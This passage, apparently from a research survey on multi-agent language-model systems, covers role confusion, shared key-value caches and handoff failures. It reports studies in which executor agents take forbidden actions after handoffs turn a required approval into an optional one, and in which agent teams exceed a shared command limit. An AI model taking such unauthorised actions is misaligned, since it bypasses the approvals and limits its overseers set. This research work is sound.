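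Luo and Laban's conversations suggest the same explanation. The Client that turned into a financial adviser also offered emotional support, which the Responder's instructions discouraged, so it may have been returning to the manner of a trained assistant more than imitating its partner. When the partner plays an assistant or a seller, imitation and habits from training would produce the same words, so an observer can't tell them apart.

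Other results are harder to explain by training. The Llama models are also trained as assistants, but they seldom echoed when they played customers. Most models kept to the role of a patient much better than that of a hotel guest, though a patient is no more like an assistant than a hotel guest is. In CAMEL, the agent that switched roles was typically the assistant, which began to give orders. That case isn't clear-cut, though, because assistants often give people lists of steps. Training models as assistants probably makes some roles less stable, but the type of training and the particular role evidently matter too.

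Role takeover also affects testing, because researchers often use a language model to play the user when they evaluate another agent. Suppose a simulated customer is supposed to report a fault and let the tested agent find the cause. If the customer slips into the assistant's role, it may suggest the answer itself, and the tested agent gets the credit. If the customer stops asking for what it wants, even a good agent may fail. The tested agent's score can't show whether the agent or the simulated customer went wrong.

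Developers of such tests have seen the problem but treated it as minor. CRMArena-Pro, a test of agents in business software cited by Shekkizhar and colleagues, reports that the simulated user departed from its character in one of 20 sampled conversations (5%). With so small a sample, the true rate could be several times higher or close to zero. Luo and Laban's Clients, also simulated users, echoed under unsuitable labels even though their instructions began, "You are a real human". Jeong and colleagues found that an unadjusted model's requests scored low, which suggests that a simulated user can be unconvincing even before it changes roles.

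Echoing can also make training data worse. Luo and Laban generated 45,000 conversations that other researchers can use to train models. If the simulated client in a conversation gives advice, a model trained on that conversation would learn that clients behave like advisers, and it might then be worse at playing a client.

### How one slip can become two

The third explanation is feedback between agents. Each agent's messages become part of the other's history, so a single slip gives both agents an example of the wrong role. If the customer agent writes "we look forward to welcoming you", the hotel agent has to reply to a message that reads as if a hotel wrote it. It may object, ignore the slip or respond as a guest, and its reply affects what the customer agent writes next.

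In the printed conversations, the partners go along with the role takeover. The car dealer accepted a sales offer from its own customer and started the paperwork. In the conversation about financial planning, the Responder agreed with the Client's advice about a budget, and when the Client offered support, it replied that it was good to have someone to chat with. By then the two had more or less swapped roles. Neither seems to have asked who was supposed to be helping whom, which would have cleared up the confusion.

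Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that an agent takes over its partner's role, which they call echoing, only in conversations with other agents, because people keep an agent in its role by correcting it, often without noticing. This is plausible, but they didn't have people play the seller, so we don't know how much of the echoing a human partner would have prevented.

Feedback between agents explains how a slip spreads better than it explains how one starts. In John Smith's booking, the hotel agent stayed in its role throughout, but the customer agent still changed roles. Li, Liu and colleagues also found that an agent drifted from its instructions even when its partner had no instructions. To measure how much feedback contributes, researchers could replace one agent with a scripted partner that never leaves its role and compare how long the other agent's slips last. They could also insert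 a slip on purpose and see whether the partner corrects it.

The instructions may also lose some influence as a conversation goes on. When a model writes a word, a mechanism called attention gives different weights to the earlier parts of the text. Li, Liu and colleagues measured how much of this weight went to the agent's instructions in a small Llama 2 model. The share stayed nearly constant while the agent wrote a message, but fell sharply from one turn to the next. They proposed that this decay contributes to drift, and devised a method called split-softmax that directs more attention to the instructions. It kept agents closer to their instructions with less loss of performance than the two alternatives they tried, one of which repeated the instructions before every user message.

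Attention decay could explain why an agent forgets that it is a customer, but not why it starts acting as a hotel instead of, say, a customer with different tastes. The new role could come from the partner's messages, the model's training, or both. A gradual loss of influence also doesn't fit how early GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 began echoing, although they echoed so rarely that the average turn at which they began may mean little.

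The explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Correct labels prevent an agent from mistaking its partner's words for its own. A role field gives it a recent reminder of its job, which should help if the original instructions have lost influence. Neither remedy changes what the model learned in training or stops the partner from going along with a mistake about roles. When the outcome of a negotiation matters, it helps to add a check outside the conversation, such as software that rejects any booking above the customer's limit. In the hotel example, that check would have stopped the $160 booking regardless of which agent believed it was the guest.

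## Do agents that share internal memory know whose goal is whose?

In some recent systems, one agent directly reads the numbers that another computed while working on its part of a task, instead of reading a written message. This leaves no "you" or "we" to misread, but the receiving agent still has to keep its own instructions apart from its partner's. Few researchers have tested whether it can.

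### What a key-value cache holds

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. It then uses attention to write the next token. It computes a query and compares it with all the earlier keys, and the better a key matches, the more that token's value contributes to the result. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes this cache as the model's working memory.

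Two agents that run on the same model have caches in the same format, so software can pass one agent's cache to the other. Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, does this by putting the sender's cache in front of the receiver's. They report that LatentMAS improved accuracy by up to 14.6% and used 70.8–83.7% fewer output tokens compared with single models and with agents that exchanged text.

Sharing caches is meant to fix unclear references as well as to save time. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cache-to-Cache* that text loses information and that natural language is ambiguous, partly because of underspecified references. In their example, a Coder agent's written instruction doesn't make clear where some content belongs, so a Writer agent puts it in the wrong place. Their system merges the two agents' caches with a small trained network. It was about 3–5% more accurate than exchanging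 text and 2.5 times as fast.

According to *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting shared caches from tampering, an agent that receives a shared cache can continue "as if it had generated those representations itself". This is convenient when all the agents have the same goal, but less so when they have different jobs or work for different people.

### A position but no owner

A model needs to know the order of its tokens. Many models encode it by rotating each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. As *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) explains, the cache of such a model always stores the fifth token of a response rotated for position 5. The model rotates queries in the same way. The match between a query q at position n and a key k at position m is

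(Rₙq)ᵀ(Rₘk) = qᵀRₘ₋ₙk

where Rₙ is the rotation for position n. The result depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. No term in it represents the agent that the key came from.

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, met this problem when they had one model reason along several paths at once and then combined the caches. Tokens on different paths had the same positions, so the model couldn't tell which path a token came from. They added a learned list of numbers, T⁽ʲ⁾, to every key and value from path j. The match then becomes

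qᵀRₘ₋ₙk + qᵀRₘ₋ₙT⁽ʲ⁾

and the second term identifies the path. A similar tag could identify an agent, but the model has to be trained to use it, and Wen and colleagues tested it only on one model's own reasoning.

A cache can still hold information about whose goal is whose if the text included it, because the keys and values in later layers also reflect the preceding words. Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026), in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, had a 7-billion-parameter model serve two clients with opposite goals from a single cache. They trained simple classifiers to identify from the cache which client a goal belonged to. The classifiers scored 0.48 at the first layer and 0.98 in the middle layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

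The model didn't use this information reliably. It departed from the current client's goal in 22% of 150 decisions and chose the other client's preferred option in 11.3%. When it saw only the current client, it had followed that client's goal in all 150 cases. The model also made such mistakes when it reread the whole conversation as text, so sharing a cache isn't their only cause.

### Two copies with different priorities

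In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether two agents could tell whose priority was whose. The agents were copies of the same model, and each read a private card about choosing one of four delivery plans. In the printed example, one copy, Lambda, prioritizes the fastest delivery, and the other, Theta, prioritizes the highest reliability. Both cards also mention Robin, a bystander who prioritizes the lowest emissions, so an answer of "lowest emissions" matches neither copy's priority.

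Only Lambda's card mentions a $6 surcharge for packages sent on a Thursday. Theta's card instead has a line of the same length about office hours, which keeps the two cards aligned token by token.

Lambda reads its card and writes a one-sentence note choosing a plan, after which its cache no longer changes. Theta does the same with its own card. The software then opens a link through which Theta's attention reads both caches. Theta writes a short reflection on its choice and answers multiple-choice questions. At each point where the model applies attention, it obtains

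o = (1 − β)o₁ + βo₂, with β = wZ₂ / (Z₁ + wZ₂)

where o₁ and o₂ are what it would have read from Theta's cache and Lambda's cache alone, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the total unscaled attention weights on each. With w = 1, the result is the same as simply joining the two caches. With w = 2, Lambda's cache counts double.

Xu ran 600 episodes with each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and varied the names, priorities and surcharges. Xu asked for the Thursday surcharge to check that Lambda's information had arrived, and also asked, "At the start of this task, which priority were you assigned?" Theta might have a good reason to adopt a new priority after reading Lambda's cache, but its original assignment can't change. Xu calls it "misclaiming" when the receiver gives its partner's priority as its own original assignment.

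With w = 1 and the two caches at the same positions, the receiver gave the right surcharge in every answer. It also misclaimed in 49.3% of answers with Qwen and 49.1% with Llama, but never without the link. Doubling the weight raised misclaiming to 95.8% with Qwen and 85.1% with Llama.

In one episode at double weight, Theta picked Plan Oak for its 97% reliability before the link opened. After the link opened, it wrote, "I chose Plan Sage because it delivers the fastest", and gave Lambda's code word as its own. "I" referred to Theta, since Theta wrote the sentence, but the choice and the reason matched Lambda's.

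The models had clear preferences between the two priorities and were not simply guessing. Qwen chose the competing priority over lowest cost in 78–90% of answers, regardless of which copy held which priority. Each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner, so a model that chose by preference and ignored ownership would make misclaims about half the time, which matches the observed rate.

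The word "you" can explain only a small part of the confusion. A receiver that reads "You were assigned the priority fastest delivery" on Lambda's card through the link could take "you" to mean itself, as it might with a forwarded message. Xu therefore rewrote the card in the third person ("Participant Lambda was assigned..."). Qwen still misclaimed in 47.8% of answers, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary card in the same set of episodes.

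The receiver also mixed up lines that weren't about itself. When the two cards listed different priorities for Robin, the receiver followed its partner's card in about half of its answers. It was failing to keep the two cards apart in general, including the line with its own assignment.

### Moving the partner's cache to the front

Systems that join caches use two main layouts. Some give both caches the same positions, as in the experiment so far, while LatentMAS and *KVComm* (2025) place the sender's cache before the receiver's. Xu reproduced the second layout by rotating Lambda's keys so that its cache ended just before Theta's first token. The wording stayed the same, including Lambda's name. The table gives the results for w = 1, in percent.

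| Receiver's answer | Qwen, same positions | Qwen, partner in front | Llama, same positions | Llama, partner in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the partner's surcharge | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Names the partner's priority as its own assignment | 49.3 | 5.0 | 49.1 | 43.4 |
| Names the partner's priority as the one it is using now | 48.4 | 6.5 | 49.5 | 5.8 |
| Names the partner's priority as the partner's | 17.3 | 12.8 | 41.0 | 31.5 |
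| Names Robin's priority as the partner's | 57.8 | 74.4 | 14.6 | 35.9 |
| Gets both its own and the partner's assignment right | 4.7 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 11.1 |

Moving the cache nearly stopped Qwen from giving the partner's priority as its own assignment, but barely reduced this error in Llama. Oddly, after the move, Llama's answers listed its own priority as the one it was using 94% of the time, but still listed the partner's as its assignment in 43% of answers.

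With Qwen, Theta named the fastest delivery less often as its own priority, but also less often as Lambda's. If Theta had learned which priority belonged to whom, it would have named the fastest delivery more often as Lambda's. Qwen mostly answered with Robin's priority, which was also its usual guess without any link. The move made the partner's priority less influential in every answer without connecting it to the partner. Each model got both assignments right in only about one episode in nine, and Llama had done slightly better by guessing without the link (12.6%).

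Qwen's 5% also depends on the wording of the question. When Xu asked about the receiver's original record by name ("which priority was Theta assigned?"), Qwen answered correctly 53.8% of the time after the move, compared with 100% without the link.

The move helped less with disputed facts. Xu repeated the test with a surcharge on the receiver's card that differed from the partner's. In Qwen, misclaiming fell from 53.8% to 7.5% after the move, but the share of answers with the partner's surcharge fell only from 50.4% to 42.2%.

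It isn't clear why the position matters so much. In Qwen at double weight, the partner's cache still received 42.6% of the attention after the move, down from 46.0%, so the receiver wasn't simply ignoring it. The move also ends the overlap and puts the partner's cache further from the questions at the same time. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that the order of joined caches affects the result and that the best order varies unpredictably between models.

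### Why asking the receiver doesn't help

Asking an agent whether it has someone else's memory may not help a builder catch the problem, because in Xu's test at double weight the answer barely depended on whose memory was linked. Without the link, Qwen answered yes only 1.1% of the time. Linking the partner's cache at the same positions raised this to 96.1%, and linking a copy of the receiver's own cache raised it to 93.9%.

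Llama said yes less often but had the same difficulty. The models' answers distinguished a partner's cache from a copy of their own with a score of only 0.52 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The answers depended on whether an extra cache was present, but hardly at all on whose it was. Neither model had any training in what a foreign cache is like, which may explain this.

Closing the link before asking the questions worked much better, cutting Qwen's misclaiming at double weight from 97.1% to 1.3%. The receiver could still answer from its own card, which remained in its cache. But closing the link also removed most of the information the receiver had gained about its partner's priority.

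### Signed and unsigned messages

Xu's comparison with written messages applies more widely, because most agents still communicate in text. In that comparison, the partner wrote a short reflection on its decision, and the software added this reflection after the receiver's card, with or without the partner's name.

When a message was signed, the receiving agent never claimed its partner's priority as its own, whether it ran on Qwen or Llama. It correctly attributed the priority to the partner in 95.2% of answers with Qwen and 86.6% with Llama. When the message was unsigned, Qwen claimed the partner's priority as its own in 14.6% of answers, while Llama still never did. Naming the sender therefore helped Qwen keep track of its own assignment.

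After an unsigned message, the receiver also said that it was now using the priority from the message in 43% of answers with Qwen and 42% with Llama. The misclaiming rate does not measure this effect. An agent can remember its own assignment and still follow someone else's. For example, if Reviewer received an unsigned note from Coder, it might correctly describe its job as checking changes and then start making changes itself.

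The experiment can't show that text is safer than a cache in general. The message contained only the partner's reflection and came after the receiver's card, while the cache held the partner's whole card and was placed before the receiver's card or over it. Xu didn't test a cache placed after the receiver's card, which would have separated the effect of order from the other differences.

### From stated answers to actions

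Both of Xu's models are small, and neither was trained to use linked caches. Xu also used a link built for the study and one family of invented tasks, so the rates may not apply to LatentMAS or other published systems. All the results come from the models' answers to questions, and Llama's conflicting answers about its assigned and current priorities show that a misclaim needn't determine what an agent would do.

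Two other 2026 studies come closer to measuring behaviour. In *LatentRemedy*, Chen, Rao and colleagues (2026) had agents reuse a cache that another agent had computed under different instructions. In one task, agent A had to choose between ways of dividing books, hats and balls. A book was worth nothing to A, a hat one point and a ball seven. A's best option gave it one ball. With agent B's cache, A mistook B's share for its own and picked an option that gave it a single book.

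When the model could reason before answering, repeating A's full instructions after the borrowed cache raised accuracy on this task from 79.1% to 99.1%, while a shorter reminder without the details lowered it to 57.7%. Without reasoning, accuracy was 9.1% with the full repetition and 20.0% when the agent computed its own cache.

In *LACO*, Chen, Wu and Lee (2026) report "agent identity confusion" between driving models that share caches. A car may brake in a clear lane because of a hazard that only the other car can see. The link is meant to share information about hidden hazards, but here it also passed on the other car's reaction. They address this by sharing only the early layers, which mainly describe the scene, and not the later layers, where the model selects an action.

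Standard tests of shared caches would probably miss such confusion. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) and *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) both substitute a cache or message from a different example to check whether a gain comes from the sender's information. Xu's receivers would probably pass these tests, because they gave the right surcharge every time.

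## What is lost when a task passes from one agent to another?

Xu's receiving agents read too much of their partner's context and mixed it up with their own. An agent that takes over a task through written messages may instead have too little context. It may read "it", "the old table", "as agreed" or "now" without the earlier text that these words depend on.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) separates self-contained turns, in which the latest message is enough for a correct answer, from referential turns, which depend on something that appears only in an earlier reply. A user's request to change "the second paragraph" of a draft is a referential turn. If the software drops the draft to save space, the model can't tell what to change.

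### Three ways to hand over the old table

Suppose the company's database has two old tables, customers_2019 and customers_2021. The user tells Planner that nobody needs the 2019 table any more, and Planner agrees to remove it. Planner then writes to Coder, "We agreed to drop the old table. You can go ahead once I have backed it up." At two o'clock Planner adds, "The backup is running now." At five o'clock, the orchestrator gives Coder's job to a new agent, Finisher.

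The orchestrator could send Finisher the full history, with names and times. It could send a summary, such as "The team agreed to drop the old table after a backup, which is running now." Or it could send a bare instruction, "Drop it now."

| What Finisher has to work out | Full history | Summary | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which table to drop | customers_2019 | Either old table | Anything in the database |
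| Who agreed | Planner and the user | "The team", perhaps without the user | No agreement mentioned |
| Who makes the backup | Planner | Not stated | No backup mentioned |
| When "now" is | Two o'clock | Two o'clock or five o'clock | Five o'clock |
| Who has to act | Coder, whom Finisher has replaced | Not stated | Finisher |

The bare instruction is the clearest of the three about who has to act and when. It also contains no condition that would make Finisher wait, so Finisher could pick a likely table and delete it.

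If the orchestrator forwards Planner's message to Finisher word for word under its own name, "I" again refers to the wrong agent. "You" refers to Finisher, which happens to be right because Finisher now has Coder's job. If the copy carries Planner's name, "I" is correct but "you" refers to Coder, so Finisher also needs to be told that it has taken over from Coder.

The software might also give Finisher all of Coder's old messages under the label "assistant". Finisher would then read Coder's "I will check that no other program uses the table" as its own promise, which is useful if the check still needs doing. But it would also read "I have checked" as a claim about its own work, although it never did the check.

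Even software designed to send the history can leave out the message that contains the task. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a bug report about PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. The software added the user's message to the history only after the model had processed the handoff, so the receiving agent never saw the task.

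### When the antecedent is missing

Finisher's summary mentions "the old table" without its antecedent, the earlier expression that showed which table it was. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which models build AI agents, describes a similar loss. An orchestrator asked a coding agent to write a program that had to read a contract from a field called file_data. The coding agent's program looked for fields called content, data and b64 instead, so it never read the contract.

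*AppSci-Bench* sorts such failures into three groups: the orchestrator never obtained the name, had it but didn't pass it on, or passed it on to a coding agent that still made a mistake. On the compliance task, programs averaged 0.18 when the orchestrator had the name but didn't pass it on, and 0.44 otherwise. The orchestrator's guidance already contained the instruction to "include relevant context", which evidently wasn't specific enough.

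Giving agents more room to write doesn't necessarily make their references clearer. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), agents that could write freely mostly used descriptions such as "the lamp", while agents with a tight message budget mostly used the simulator's identifiers. An identifier such as customers_2019 is shorter and clearer than a description, as long as the receiver can look it up.

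### When the reason is missing

Finisher might be told exactly which table to drop but not why. Archiving the table would do just as well if the aim is to save space, but keeping a backup would defeat the purpose if the user wants the customers' details erased.

*Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that lost track of their task. In each of twelve pairs of open models, a Designer agent made suggestions and a Programmer agent wrote code in C. Their only task was "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci", and they passed the work back and forth for up to 10,000 rounds.

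Four pairs started with a correct program. One, a pair of DeepSeek-R1 agents, kept it to the end. The other three lost it after 3, 21 and 69 rounds, usually after the Designer turned to a related topic, and never recovered it. The remaining eight pairs never had a correct program, and in two of them the agents also swapped roles. The Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 pairs wrote C code that always compiled but never produced the game, so a test that only checked whether the code ran would have missed the failure.

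The agents' standing instructions described only their roles, and the task arrived in a separate message. Basu and colleagues write that a limit of 4,096 tokens was enough to keep the full history. That is only about 3,000 words, and some pairs repeated themselves for thousands of rounds. If the limit applied to the history, the task may have dropped out of it. One task and twelve pairs are too few to show how often agents lose a solution this way.

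An agent may also fail to pass on a reason because it hasn't yet worked that reason out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), one agent played eight "lives" and kept its whole history. In a chain of eight agents, each played one life and inherited only a 300-character note. By the end, the chain had reached the level the single agent reached after about four lives. The notes did not carry over 19% to 48% of the gain from having a history, depending on the model.

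Telling the agents what to write didn't reduce the loss. Some rules become apparent only over several lives, so an agent that has played just one can't describe them, however clearly it writes.

### When the record of who decided is missing

A summary can mention a condition and still make it seem optional. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. A reviewer agent first correctly identified an obstacle, such as a missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executor agent chose an action without seeing the full policy. In one example, the model wrote in the handoff that the approval was a formality that could come later, and the executor asked to send the document.

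A handoff that no longer treats an obstacle as binding doesn't always lead to a forbidden action. When the handoff passed the obstacle on unchanged, no executor chose a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs no longer treated the obstacle as binding, but executors chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the handoff deferred responsibility for the obstacle, 76.7% of handoffs no longer treated it as binding, and executors chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases.

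Sun and colleagues also repaired 64 handoffs by adding an instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it, and what the executor could do instead. Over 128 runs, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. It was still zero when the handoffs left out who could resolve the condition, but 7.0% when they left out the instruction to stop. An executor evidently can hold back without knowing who can approve an action, but it needs to know this to ask for approval.

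The executor took forbidden actions at high rates partly because its instructions told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. Asking it to check its authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6% without correcting the handoff. This check would protect the database, but the next agent would still receive a false record of what the user had approved.

### How much a better summary recovers

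*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of handing over unfinished work. Six models took over 739 invented tasks from GPT-5. The models received either the most recent part of the transcript, a structured record of the same length, or the full history. The record listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. A model passed a task only if it met every requirement, such as keeping to a choice the user had confirmed or not repeating an address change. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model passed.

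| Receiving model | Recent transcript | Structured record | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0 | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7 | 42.9 | 53.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 42.2 |

The structured record closed between 53% and 83% of the gap between the recent transcript and the full history. The comparison slightly favours the record, because in the 148 file-work tasks the model that wrote it had information about which fields the final report needed. Kimi K2's average score, which includes partial credit, was lower with the record than with the recent transcript.

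No model passed more than 57.9% of the tasks even with the full history, so having the antecedent in the text doesn't ensure that a model uses it. Li, Maeda and colleagues selected tasks that depend on earlier messages, so the gaps would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

The receiving agent can also get the history as a file to search when needed. *AgentBaton* (2026) found that when a cheaper model handed over to a more capable one, the file generally worked at least as well as putting the history in the receiver's context, and it usually cost much less. When the more capable model handed over to the cheaper one, having the history in context was more accurate in most cases for two of the three capable models.

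### Two halves of one maze

Two agents can have all the information they need between them and still fail because they read the same words differently. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone, with either the complete map or two partial maps that each hid about half the squares. It then worked with a copy of itself, and each agent saw only one of the partial maps. The agents had up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move.

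The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal. Nearly every model did reliably worse with a partner than alone. A single agent with both half-hidden maps had the same information as the pair, so missing information can't explain the difference between those two conditions.

In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and its partner gave them as (column, row). The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same either way, so neither agent noticed the difference. The partner's map had a wall just below the start, and the partner reported it as "(1,2)". The first agent took this to mean the square to the right of the start, which was open on its own map. It apologised for suggesting that square and agreed to move down instead, into the wall.

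One sentence stating that the row comes first would have prevented this misreading. But the first agent had also reported a hidden square as open, which that sentence wouldn't have fixed. Other pairs made similar reporting mistakes, so unclear reference accounts for only part of the gap.

OpenAI's o3 avoided the problem by opening with its numbering scheme and the contents of every square. Two o3 agents averaged 0.88, compared with 0.39 for two GPT-4.1-mini agents. Mixed pairs averaged 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. After a vague opening from GPT-4.1-mini, o3 partly copied that style and no longer described the whole map.

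Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before a second GPT-4.1-mini agent took its place. This pair did substantially better than two GPT-4.1-mini agents that had worked together from the start. The new agent inherited o3's opening message, which had already established what the coordinates meant. The later o3 joined a conversation between the weaker agents, the less it helped. These are mostly 2025 models, and newer ones may explain their coordinates more reliably.

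### When no wording would help

If Planner knows which table "the old table" is but Finisher doesn't, a better message can solve the problem. If neither knows, they have to get new information. Heng (2026) states this distinction formally in *Global Coherence*.

Let Ω(x) be what an agent observes in situation x, and C(x) the set of actions that are valid there. The agent can guarantee a valid action only if, for every possible observation y,

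⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all x with Ω(x) = y

In words, all the situations that look the same to the agent must have at least one valid action in common.

Suppose Finisher has to drop one of the two old tables and can't tell which. Dropping customers_2019 is valid in one situation and dropping customers_2021 in the other, so no single choice is valid in both. If Finisher guesses, the best chance of being right that it can guarantee is one in two. With k such situations, each needing a different action, that falls to 1/k. If Finisher may wait or ask the user, doing so avoids the mistake in both situations, but the job stays unfinished until an answer arrives.

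Heng proves that agents can't tell two situations apart by talking among themselves if their combined information is the same in both. In one test, three teams made, undid and restored changes to a shared setting, and a model had to work out the setting's current state. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. With that event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, about as many as it would by guessing among three possibilities, even with more reasoning, reviewers or voting. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

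Agents can also jointly break a rule when each makes a decision that is correct given what it can see. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10. Each sees that nothing has been spent and spends 6, which is within the limit, but together they have spent 12. Similarly, if a rule on Planner's channel requires that one copy of the customer data always remain, Coder could check that the backup exists and delete the table while Reviewer checks that the table exists and deletes the backup.

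Checking agents in pairs may not catch the problem either. Heng gives an example with three values, A, B and C. One pair of agents requires A = B, another requires B = C, and the third requires A ≠ C. Any two of these requirements can hold together, but all three can't.

Even sharing the relevant number may not keep agents within a joint limit. In another of the tests, a team of agents allowed 20 commands in total exceeded that limit in all five runs. When shown a running count, the agents still exceeded it in four runs out of five. When the software refused the 21st command, no run went over. Five runs is a small sample, but the results fit the argument that something has to enforce a shared limit, however clearly the agents describe it to each other.

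### Knowing what the other agent needs

To write a complete handoff, an agent has to know what the receiver knows and needs. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to build a test of this ability from real failures. They started with records of multi-agent runs that annotators had marked as showing misalignment between agents. A record was usable if it met four conditions: it showed another agent's knowledge, beliefs, intentions or role; someone had acted without taking this into account; the record made a better action clear; and it allowed a question with a reasonably clear answer.

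Only 39 of the 242 records examined in *ToMAS* met all four conditions. In one, a Supervisor agent was dealing with account passwords although a Spotify agent needed an access token. In another, a Coder agent wrote hours and minutes in the hour field of a scheduling command, which accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The resulting question is what the Tester agent should have checked. The Spotify case is about what a partner needs, but the scheduling error began with a false belief about the software. Neither depends on a misread pronoun, so *ToMAS* covers a wider problem than unclear reference.

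Two people classified 18 records and agreed on 17, a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Eight of the 18 were easy to rule out because they involved a partner that only ran code. The two people agreed on nine of the other ten.

Ishfaq and Melo also trained a very small model on the 39 questions, but the training barely changed it. It passed the same two of 28 new questions before and after, and the scoring only measured how closely its wording matched a reference answer. The questions could still help test larger models, but so far they don't show how well agents understand each other's needs.

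### Fuller instructions or one history

Developers disagree about whether to improve handoffs or avoid them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends several subagents to search for information at the same time. At first, the lead agent could give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

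"The semiconductor shortage" could refer to more than one shortage, so adding a year would have made the reference clear. The year wouldn't have stopped two subagents from doing the same searches, because each also needed instructions on which part of the work to do.

One day earlier, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had published the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). In Yan's example, two subagents split the work of copying the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. Giving both subagents the user's original request may not prevent this, because its meaning can depend on earlier conversation and tool results. Yan therefore advises sharing the agents' full histories.

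Even then, two subagents working at the same time could choose clashing visual styles. Yan's simplest solution is to have one agent do all the steps in order, with the whole history available. For very long tasks, another model can compress the history into its key events and decisions, though Yan says this is hard to get right.

Nobody had chosen a style when the subagents started, so no instruction could have referred to one. The clash of styles therefore isn't a problem of unclear reference, and fuller instructions would help only if the lead agent chose a style first.

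Anthropic reports that its multi-agent system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. That isn't strong evidence for better delegation, because multi-agent systems also used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for agents in general. On another test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Yan's 2025 post gives no measurements. The two companies also described different work. Anthropic's subagents mainly gathered information, and the company says most coding tasks suit multi-agent systems less well.

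By April 2026, Cognition had changed its position somewhat. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, recommends letting several agents contribute ideas while only one makes changes. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. According to Yan, the review agent works best when it starts without the coding agent's history, partly because it can then question choices that the coding agent took for granted. The coding agent, which has the user's request, decides which findings to act on. Withholding the reason for a task from one agent can therefore be useful, as long as another agent still has it. Yan doesn't publish a comparison of reviewers with and without the history.

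Yan also found that manager agents wrongly assume the agents they create share their knowledge. A manager that makes this mistake has no reason to replace "the old table" with the table's name. Letting only one agent make changes limits the harm, because the worst any other agent can do after misreading a handoff is give bad advice.

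## How many failures of multi-agent systems come from these confusions?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers either set up a confusion or went looking for one. Their results show that unclear reference can make agents fail, but not how often it does in ordinary work. The closest thing to a count comes from failure taxonomies, which sort the ways systems fail into named categories called failure modes. The two taxonomies most relevant to agents don't list unclear reference among their main categories, so any estimate has to start from related categories.

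### From transcripts to percentages

Researchers build a failure taxonomy from traces, which are complete records of a system's runs. They read some of the traces, describe what went wrong, group similar descriptions and define each group. Several annotators then label the same traces independently. If the annotators disagree too often, the researchers rewrite the definitions and repeat the labeling. Once agreement is high enough, a language model or human annotators label the remaining traces.

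The best-known taxonomy of multi-agent failures is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The third version of the paper covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT. The models include GPT-4o and CodeLlama, which newer models have since replaced.

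Annotators who labelled the same 15 traces agreed very well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. But OpenAI's o1 labelled most of the collection, so the published percentages depend mainly on o1's judgement. Its labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. Those averages are little evidence of how well it detects rare modes. If a mode occurs in one trace out of 30, a judge that never reports it will still be correct on about 97% of traces.

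The 14 percentages seem to be shares of all the labels, not of the traces, because they add up to about 100 even though one trace can have several labels. If 100 traces received 200 labels, 14 of them for failing to ask a question, that failure would account for 7% of the labels but occur in 14% of the traces.

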